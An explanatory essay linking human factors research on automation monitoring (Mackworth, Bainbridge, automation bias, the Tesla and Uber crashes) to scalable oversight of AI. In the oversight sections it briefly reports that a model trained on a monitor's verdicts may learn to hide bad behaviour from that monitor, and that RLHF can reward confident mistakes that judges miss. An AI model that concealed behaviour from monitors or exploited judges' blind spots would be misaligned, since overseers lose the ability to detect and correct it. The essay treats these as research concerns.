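# The ironies of automation and the problem of overseeing AI

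## What are human factors research and scalable oversight?

Human factors research, also called ergonomics, studies how people perform with machines and systems, and how to design these for the people who use them. The field grew out of work on radar sets and cockpits in the 1940s. Scalable oversight is a problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. The problem is how people can reliably supervise AI systems when human checking is too scarce or too weak for the task. Machine learning researchers have worked on it under that name since 2016. Both subjects concern situations in which a machine does the work and a person is responsible for what it does.

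### Human factors research

The standard definition of human factors, in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E*, covers both a science and a profession. The science studies the interactions between people and the other elements of a system, and the profession applies the findings to design, to improve human well-being and the performance of the whole system. The field treats the person and the machine as parts of one system. When an operator makes a mistake, a researcher will usually ask what about the display, the procedure or the job made the mistake likely.

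That habit of mind comes from the Second World War. In 1939, a group at Cambridge University under the psychologist Frederic Bartlett began working on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured forces, according to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), a history written largely from memory by an early member of the field. One of the group, Norman Mackworth, worked on a problem with radar. British aircraft were patrolling the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and observers on board had to watch a radar scope through long flights for the occasional blip. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines went undetected. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Research Council, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate. He simulated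 the task in the laboratory with a display called the Clock Test and found the same decline. His practical aim was modest. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the work as a search for the best length of shift.

In the best-known cockpit case, American pilots of several types of warplane kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, an Army airfield in Ohio, had the job of finding out why. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47, the controls were farther apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. So Chapanis blamed the cockpit's design. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control, and by Roscoe's account the pilots of the modified planes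 stopped raising their wheels on the runway.

After the war Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones, working at the same airfield, looked for such traps more systematically. For the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they collected 270 accounts of errors that pilots had made in reading their instruments. The most common single error, misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, made up 13 percent of the accounts. In another 17 percent, the pilot read an indication backwards, so the correction made matters worse. Since these were only the errors that pilots remembered and reported, the percentages don't measure how often each error occurred per flight. But Fitts and Jones also found that the errors were not confined to pilots of any one level of experience, which suggested that more training or better selection would only help so much. They concluded that proper design could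 eliminate most of the errors, though only after much more research on what people need from a display.

The first textbook, co-written by Chapanis, followed in 1949, and aviation remained the main field of application. Waterson (2011), in *World War II and other historical influences*, argues that the new discipline also had a peacetime cause in Britain, the drive to raise industrial productivity, which brought it into contact with factories.

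### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a February 1983 workshop, divides the history of human factors research into three waves. Researchers in the first wave studied dials and levers. In the second, they studied the person and the machine as a single control loop, as when a pilot holds an aircraft level by correcting each small deviation by hand. In the third, they studied supervisory control, in which a computer makes the corrections and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about supervisory control in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

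The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop", meaning that it repeatedly measures the state of the process, compares it with the target, and acts, without waiting for the person.

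For example, an airline pilot in cruise enters a route and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold them. The pilot checks that the aircraft is doing what it should, enters a new altitude when air traffic control asks for one, and takes over by hand if something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy break such work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, and learn from the experience to plan better next time. On a quiet flight, the pilot spends most of the time monitoring.

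An operator in the control room of a nuclear power station has a similar job, but the work is divided differently between person and machine. If the plant departs far enough from normal, electronic safeguards act automatically and the operator takes the follow-up actions. The operator manages less threatening failures from start to finish. Sheridan and Hennessy report that in 1984 people were generally believed to handle unusual situations far better than any computer. One reason was that engineers could not write down the equations and criteria a computer would need in those situations, so they relied on a person to handle whatever they could not specify.

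Supervisory control already had two known difficulties. First, it consists largely of watching, which Mackworth's radar observers had done badly. Roscoe calls it a common observation that people are poor watchkeepers, and says that the once radical idea of having machines monitor people, instead of the reverse, has become a cornerstone of system design. Second, the supervisor may not understand enough. Sheridan and Hennessy write that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening at once, and may be unable to weigh all the factors relevant to a decision even with all the information available. They thought the remedy was to design better what the system shows and suggests to the supervisor. AI researchers worry about a very similar situation, in which a person has the information but cannot fully assess it.

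### Training an AI model on human judgments

AI researchers arrived at that figure differently, through the way they train their models. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not very good at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model at this early stage was given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two tidy sentences.

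Much of the difference in manner comes from the method in Lambert's title, usually shortened to RLHF. It has three steps. Developers begin with a model that can follow a question. They then have people compare answers to the same question and mark which is better, and from many such choices they train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score that predicts what people would prefer. Finally they let the first model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual link between scores and choices, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

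e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73 percent chance. Training runs the formula in reverse to find the scores that best explain people's choices.

This procedure trains the model on which answers the judges picked, whether or not those answers are true or useful. Careless mistakes by the judges tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that the judges share do not. If they regularly prefer a confident answer because they can't see the mistake in it, the reward model will score confident mistakes highly, and the language model will learn to make them. For some tasks, a program can check the answers instead of human judges, and Lambert treats training on such tasks as a newer method used alongside RLHF. For other tasks, the training is only as good as the judges, and collecting many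 good judgments remains slow and expensive.

### The two meanings of scalable oversight

The original problem of "scalable oversight", as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined it, was that a designer may have a way of telling good behaviour from bad that takes too many resources to use often. The paper's running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for each of the thousands of trials from which the robot learns. Training therefore has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot trained to pass that check may sweep the mess under the rug.

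Amodei and colleagues discuss remedies that make better use of the user's limited attention. In one, the robot sees its true reward on only a fraction of its trials (they suggest an experiment with a random 10 percent) and has to learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward on the rest. These remedies all assume that a user who spent a few hours on the evaluation would judge correctly.

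Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, drop that assumption. They cite the 2016 paper for the term, but they define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it must keep working when the model knows important things that its supervisors don't, or is deliberately misleading them. Giving supervisors a few more hours may not help, just as someone who doesn't understand why a move in a board game is strong may not work it out by looking at it for longer. Their own experiment, in which people questioned an unreliable chatbot, was a small first test of whether researchers could study this problem with the models of the day.

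Researchers at Google DeepMind have since renamed scalable oversight "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, explain that the older term can also mean spreading oversight across many inputs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set the target that the human's feedback should be as good as if that human understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them.

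The new name doesn't separate the two problems cleanly. In one of Shah and colleagues' illustrations, a human trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plainly lacks the understanding to do so. Another is a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers could check if they had a very long time. The results of Jain and colleagues also mix the two problems. They had an AI system and several hundred people recruited online check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. The AI system was right 87.7 percent of the time and the average human rater 75.1 percent. The answer key came from other, high-quality human raters, so people could do the task, but the recruits had not been selected for skill at checking facts and were getting through about 25 sentences an hour. In practice an overseer will often be short of both time and understanding,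 and how much each contributes will vary from task to task.

### Oversight in training and oversight in use

Another distinction, between training-time and run-time oversight, matters more for any comparison with pilots and control rooms. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, using human judgments made with AI assistance as the training signal. This is training-time oversight. The second is to limit the damage if the training has failed, by monitoring what the model does and restricting what it can reach. The monitoring is run-time oversight when a person checks the system in use and can stop or correct it.

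Pilots and control-room operators do the second kind of work. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot changes the current flight but not the autopilot itself. In supervisory control, the human learns at the end of the five-step cycle, whereas in RLHF the machine does, so mistakes have different consequences. An operator who misses an alarm may cause one accident, possibly a terrible one, within minutes. A rater who approves a bad answer has no effect that day, but if enough raters approve the same kind of bad answer, the model develops a habit that affects all its later conversations. The rater also has no emergency to handle and can, in principle, take longer or ask a colleague.

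The two kinds of oversight overlap. Jain and colleagues want human ratings that can be used for training, evaluation and monitoring. Amodei and colleagues consider having a person approve a robot's risky actions while it is still learning. This gives the person a job like a pilot's during training, with a similar problem, because the actions may come too often or too fast for anyone to judge. Shah and colleagues, however, see a reason to keep the two apart. If developers train a model on its monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up, a risk that designers of an ordinary autopilot don't face.

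By 2016, human factors researchers had spent some seventy years studying people who supervise machines. How much of the AI researchers' problem they had already described depends on what Bainbridge argued in 1983 and whether the evidence supports her. That evidence concerns how well people monitor automated systems and whether they can still take over after a machine has been doing the work. The answer also depends on how far findings about run-time oversight apply to training, and on whether the two fields recommend the same remedies. If the match is close, it raises the questions of how often the two literatures cite each other, from the reference list of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* onwards, and why they don't do so more. Another question is whether anyone would have found the oversight problem if AI safety researchers had not looked for it.

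## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job both harder and more important, although the usual aim is to depend on the operator less. She wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator in a control room keeps quantities such as temperature and flow close to their targets, and took some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge, then at University College London, presented a first version at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, and the engineering journal *Automatica* published the five-page revision as a "Brief Paper".

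Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She started from an observation that Bibby and colleagues made at a control engineering congress in 1975. They wrote that even an electric power network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve it, and drew what they called the paradoxical conclusion that an automated system is still a system of people and machines. Bainbridge added that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

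### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge begins with a designer who wants to remove operators from the system because he or she thinks they are unreliable and inefficient. One problem is that designers also make errors, which she says can be a major source of operating problems. She gives no figures. People who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because operators report some kinds of error more readily than others and investigators may disagree about an error's source.

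The other problem, which underlies the rest of the paper, is that designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps whatever remains. In a given plant, normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. Sheridan and Hennessy described nuclear power stations that divided the work in a similar way. Bainbridge objects that nobody designs the resulting job. The operator may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone could do them.

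In practice the operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge discusses takeover first because its difficulties also affect monitoring.

### Taking over

Bainbridge cites several studies, from a 1974 collection edited by Edwards and Lees, of how operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators make as few adjustments as possible, and the output moves quickly and smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge then says, without citing a source, that physical skills deteriorate when they aren't used, especially the fine judgment of how large a correction to make and when to make it. If she is right, a formerly experienced operator who has been watching an automatic plant may now be an inexperienced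 one.

An operator who is in practice knows what an adjustment will do without waiting to see its effect. One who is out of practice has to make the adjustment, wait for the readings to change and then interpret them. A strange reading could mean either that the plant is faulty or that the adjustment was clumsy, and correcting clumsy adjustments is extra work. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that an operator who takes over ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, whereas automation tends to leave the operator less skilled and busier.

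Pilot trainers had noticed something similar, as Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA reported in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), which Bainbridge cites several times. When copilots on large, highly automated jets were promoted to captain on smaller jets with much simpler equipment, trainers saw that their flying skills had slipped. One training manager described good copilots who had become inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011, a highly automated airliner. His airline doubled their en-route training time. These are trainers' impressions, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident attributed even partly to lost flying proficiency. They also noticed that many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep in practice.

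An operator who takes over must work out what is wrong as well as move the controls well. If the fault is unfamiliar, the operator must understand the process well enough to devise a new strategy. Bainbridge sees two obstacles for someone who has only monitored the machine. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, as anyone can confirm by trying to recall a school subject they once passed an exam in. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without suitable exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge supports these claims with the reader's own experience and cites no experiment that compares operators trained in different ways.

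This led Bainbridge to worry about the next generation of operators. The people who monitored the automated plants of 1983 had mostly learned the work by running plants by hand. She reports "some concern" that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a plant's good record in its early years would be a poor guide to its later ones, because that record depends partly on skills that operators no longer learn there. She had no data on this and could hardly have had any, since the later operators had not yet started work.

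Even a highly skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge calls this knowledge "working storage" and distinguishes it from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. It consists less of readings than of the results of thinking about them, such as a prediction that a tank will soon be full and a decision about what to do then. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automatic plant has had no such preparation, and must either act on minimal information or spend time checking and thinking first.

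Bainbridge bases her claim that operators need a running picture of the plant on her own earlier research and on operators' custom of arriving early for their shifts. This need is separate from the need for skill, because practice on a simulator last month cannot show an operator the plant's present state. She acknowledges that a running picture would not help when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, because only an automatic response is fast enough.

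### Monitoring

These problems remain even if the operator's only duty is to watch and to call a supervisor when something looks wrong, because the supervisor then has to take over and will be out of practice too.

Watching is also hard in itself. Citing Mackworth's research, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. She infers that it is "humanly impossible" for people to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, and that an automatic alarm with a sound must do it. Of the paper's claims, this one has the best-known data behind it, but the data came from simpler tasks than running a plant. Wiener and Curry had been more careful about applying such data in 1980. They pointed out that vigilance experiments mostly tested whether people could detect something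 like a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to reason. A pilot with 100 miles to go at 200 miles an hour, burning 100 gallons an hour, has to work out that the flight needs 50 gallons and that 40 in the tank will not be enough. They listed as an open question whether performance on that sort of monitoring also declines with time on watch.

If an alarm monitors the equipment, someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Bainbridge says the operator is poorly suited to this because people do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. A second alarm to check the first would also need checking. Managers traditionally tried to make operators pay attention by having them write the readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

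An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If something pushes a variable away from its target, the controller pushes it back, so the operator can't see the trend until the controller can no longer compensate. By then the operator has a serious problem and no history of it to study. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. Wiener and Curry had similarly complained that autopilots could disconnect so "gracefully" that the crew did not notice. A Pan American Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic went into a steep descending spiral after its autopilot disengaged, and lost 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

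In the worst of Wiener and Curry's examples, an alarm did sound. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines crew was approaching Miami when the light confirming that the landing gear was safe failed to come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot to investigate, and the captain and first officer took the lamp assembly apart and struggled to put it back. While they worked, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow spiral downwards. The cockpit recorder picked up the chime that warned of a departure from altitude, but the crew never noticed the descent and flew into the ground. Wiener and Curry warn that such brief summaries simplify a complex chain of causes, and this crew was busy rather than drowsy after a long watch. Still, the case suggests that adding an alarm may not solve the monitoring problem.

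### The impossible task

The operator's difficulties so far have come from inattention and lack of practice. Bainbridge then makes a more serious argument that would apply even to a perfectly alert operator.

A company installs a control computer because the computer does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is working properly. To do so, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which is not obvious in a batch process, where the variables have to follow a particular path over time. Special training or displays can solve that problem. But if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. Even with special training or displays, a person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules.

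The operator can only judge from a distance whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not adequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for accepting some and rejecting others. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

She cites no study for any of this. She reasons from the purpose of the machine, and her reasoning contains two arguments. The first is about speed. An operator with a printout and a few hours might be able to confirm that the computer had followed its rules, so the check is impossible only because it must be done in real time. The second is about competence, since extra time may not help an operator whose judgment is inadequate.

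However, the competence argument assumes that people who could not have made a decision well also cannot recognise a bad one, and that is often false. A passenger who could never land an airliner can tell that it is heading for the sea. A less capable monitor can help when a bad decision produces a visibly bad result while there is still time to act. The task is "impossible" only when the decision looks fine until the damage is done. Bainbridge did not try to establish how common such cases are, and their frequency will differ between a chemical plant and any other system to which one applies her argument.

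### The final irony

Bainbridge also described the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance for the operator to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, operators working at night would take over control by hand unless a manager was there to stop them. She said that skill is a large part of a worker's status, and that people whose jobs have been reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of that status.

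Bainbridge cites mixed evidence on the effects of automation. In a preliminary study of control systems by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), operators reported less stress and better health when the process was highly controllable, whether control was manual or by adequate automatic equipment. A greater feeling of achievement was also associated with high controllability, a good interface and a rich pattern of activities. These are correlations, so the causes are uncertain. Among experiments on performance, Ephrath described one in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when managing a single loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

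Training to make up for lost skill is hardest to provide where operators need it most, because no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so companies expect operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

Operators get plenty of practice in thinking about the process when a plant has frequent alarms, but not when it is very reliable. Bainbridge therefore says the final irony is perhaps that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators. This conclusion follows from her claim that knowledge develops only through use, and is only as strong as that claim. It is also awkward for the company, because a long run without trouble is what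 would persuade a manager to cut the training budget.

Wiener and Curry had looked at reliability differently. They suggested that operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and become good at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment have little need to detect failures. They guessed that an intermediate level might be the insidious one, because the equipment seems highly reliable but still fails often enough to matter. They differ from Bainbridge partly in emphasis. A rare failure still requires a competent operator if it could destroy the plant.

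Neither view implies that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose a plant has ten failures a year, and its well-practised operators mishandle 2 percent of them, which gives one accident every five years. Better automation cuts the failures to one a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10 percent. That gives one accident every ten years, so the plant is twice as safe even though its operators are five times as likely to mishandle a failure. With different numbers it would be less safe, and Bainbridge's reasoning doesn't specify the numbers. Wiener and Curry report one clear gain from aviation. After Congress required airliners to carry an automatic warning of approaching ground in 1974, accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically, even though pilots often complained about the device's false alarms.

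### Earlier warnings

Most of the individual ironies had therefore been described before 1983. Wiener and Curry had already written about poor monitoring, slipping skills and alarms that crews ignored. They also described an accident in which an automatic safety device led to the error it was meant to prevent. Some propeller aircraft carried a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and automatically feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air, so that the crew wouldn't shut down the wrong engine in a hurry. On a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles in 1979, a broken hose set off the device on the right engine, which had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, with loss of life.

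Wiener and Curry left many general points as questions, such as how quickly manual skills deteriorate and whether a person needs time to warm up when changing from passive monitor to active controller. Bainbridge answered such questions, sometimes with more confidence than the evidence allowed. She also traced the difficulties to a common source, which is that designers automate what they can and leave a person responsible for the rest.

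An older argument about speed came from a different Wiener, Norbert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology known for *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape people's control by being faster than they are, even if it is no more intelligent. People may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps, much as a driver may react to a wall only after hitting it. A switch that stops the machine is not enough, because people must also know when to use it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

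His leading example was a checkers program that used the record of past games to work out how much weight to give factors such as the mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Such programming, he wrote, leaves designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. If they also cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

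The lecture behind his article had made headlines, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel attributed his losses at checkers to the program's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel thought people would remain in control because a machine could do nothing until someone had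 shown it how, which required a still greater understanding.

Samuel had a good answer to the fear that computers would acquire wills of their own, but not to the point about speed. His explanation of the checkers program supports that point, since nobody can check in time an analysis that would take them years. Nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, but that doesn't help when they put in the wrong thing, as the bottle factory's owner did. The real disagreement was over whether writing a learning procedure is enough to understand what it will learn. Samuel expected understanding and control to grow together. He had not changed his mind about the dangers two decades later, when he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981).

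Burck reports that Johnson and Kobler, also writing in *Science*, had meanwhile warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally making the judgments to make them. Bainbridge's thirty references include neither that article nor Norbert Wiener's. Unlike the checkers program, the computer in her paper learns nothing and follows rules that someone has written down. Samuel's reply does not affect her argument, because a computer with no will of its own, doing exactly what its designers specified, can still be too fast and too complicated for the operator to check.

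## How well do people monitor automated systems?

Mackworth's figures are less bleak than the half-hour limit that Bainbridge drew from them.

*The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes the Clock Test, in which 25 men spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They pressed a key whenever they saw the pointer make a double step, which it did twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second, 27 percent in the third and 28 percent in the fourth.

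Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Nearly all of it occurred in the first hour, and after two hours the men still caught more than seven in ten double steps. That would be a poor rate for finding submarines, but it shows that the task was far from "humanly impossible". Mackworth also found that a telephone message in the middle of the watch restored performance, and that shorter spells, rest breaks and feedback on results helped. Amphetamines also helped in the short term.

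The men may not have become any worse at seeing. Signal detection theory, which later researchers applied to such experiments, separates a watcher's ability to tell a signal from its absence from his willingness to report one. A watcher who wants to keep the total cost of his mistakes low should report a signal only if

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the share of events that are signals and L is how many times likelier the observation is if a signal occurred than if it didn't. In the Clock Test 12 movements in every 1,800 were double steps. If both mistakes cost the same, a man should have pressed the key only when what he saw was about 149 times likelier to come from a double step than from a single one. Someone who begins by expecting more signals will become more reluctant to report them as he learns how rare they are, and he will miss more of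 them while remaining just as alert. Researchers have found both kinds of change, a loss of sensitivity and a growing reluctance, in different tasks.

Unlike the men Mackworth tested, who had nothing else to do and no machine doing the job for them, people who supervise automation usually have other work and a machine that is nearly always right.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), tested that situation with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers who were not pilots kept a marker on a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the system failed to correct a fault, and the volunteer had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched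 between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose system had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with 82 percent for those whose system's reliability kept changing. But other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the system's reliability was constant.

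Unlike on Mackworth's dial, dull watching did little harm by itself over these periods. People monitored poorly when other work competed for their attention and the machine's steady record gave them no particular reason to look back at it. The Eastern Airlines crew who flew into the ground while repairing a lamp were in much the same position. Giving bored operators extra duties could therefore make their monitoring worse.

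### Following the machine's advice

Many automated aids also tell people what to do. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half had only the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was.

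When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, making errors of commission. Automation bias includes both kinds of error, in which people rely on an aid's advice or lack of an alert instead of checking for themselves.

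The same researchers also tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, because students have little flying experience and little to lose (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). The pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to handle. When a false message warned of an engine fire, they shut down the engine even though no other instrument showed a fire. Many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. In later experiments, students who expected to have to justify their accuracy made fewer errors, but two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

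Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on where a person's attention goes. Someone who has stopped looking at a gauge will commit an error of omission if the aid fails to report a fault, and an error of commission if the aid reports one that doesn't exist.

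The automation in these experiments fails artificially often, because researchers need several failures an hour to collect enough data in an afternoon. Real operators see far fewer failures, which gives them less reason to check, but they also have far more to lose if they miss one. The experiments show that the effect exists and what makes it larger, but their results are not estimates of how often a working pilot misses something.

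### Misuse, disuse and abuse

People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on people, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Designers who leave the operator whatever was too hard to automate, as Bainbridge described, commit abuse in this sense. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse tends to produce both misuse and disuse.

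Disuse often starts with false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 readings contains a fault, and that an alarm detects 99 percent of faults but also goes off on 1 percent of healthy readings. In a million readings, it will detect 99 of the 100 faults and give 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An operator who ignores the alarm because it is usually false is right about how often it is wrong, but will also ignore it when there is a fault. Designers who set the alarm to miss as few faults as possible may have overlooked how rare faults are.

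A perfectly calibrated operator would use automation neither too much nor too little. That is hard when the machine keeps improving, because the right amount of checking changes with it.

### When a better machine lets through more harm

Out-of-practice operators may still have fewer accidents if their plant seldom fails, and a similar trade-off applies to checking a machine's output. Suppose a person checks 1,000 outputs. A share p of them are wrong, and the person detects a share d of the errors. The number of errors missed is

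1,000 × p × (1 − d).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 10 percent of them wrong, which keeps its overseer alert enough to detect 80 percent of the errors. The other 20 errors get through. A better system gets only 1 percent wrong, but its overseer has relaxed and detects 30 percent of the errors, so 7 get through. Even if the second overseer detected none, only 10 would get through.

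But some errors do more harm than others. With the better system, 7 errors get through instead of 20, so it does more harm overall if each one is more than about 2.9 times as harmful. This could happen if the remaining errors are the subtle ones, or if people trust the better system with more serious work. If people use it for three times as many outputs, 21 errors get through, although they also get three times as much work done.

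Most experiments on monitoring measure only d. The harm per error and the amount of use have to come from outside the simulator.

### Two road crashes

In two fatal car crashes, investigators found that the person at the wheel had not been watching the road. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged hit a truck that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Tesla's design had allowed him to stay disengaged from driving for a long time. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

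Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, quote the Board's explanation that the car could not recognise the impending crash, so it neither slowed down nor gave a warning. A driver who took the lack of a warning to mean the road was clear would have made an error of omission much like that of Skitka's students. A hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking, and the Board also found that monitoring the driver through the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

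The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system went wrong. According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

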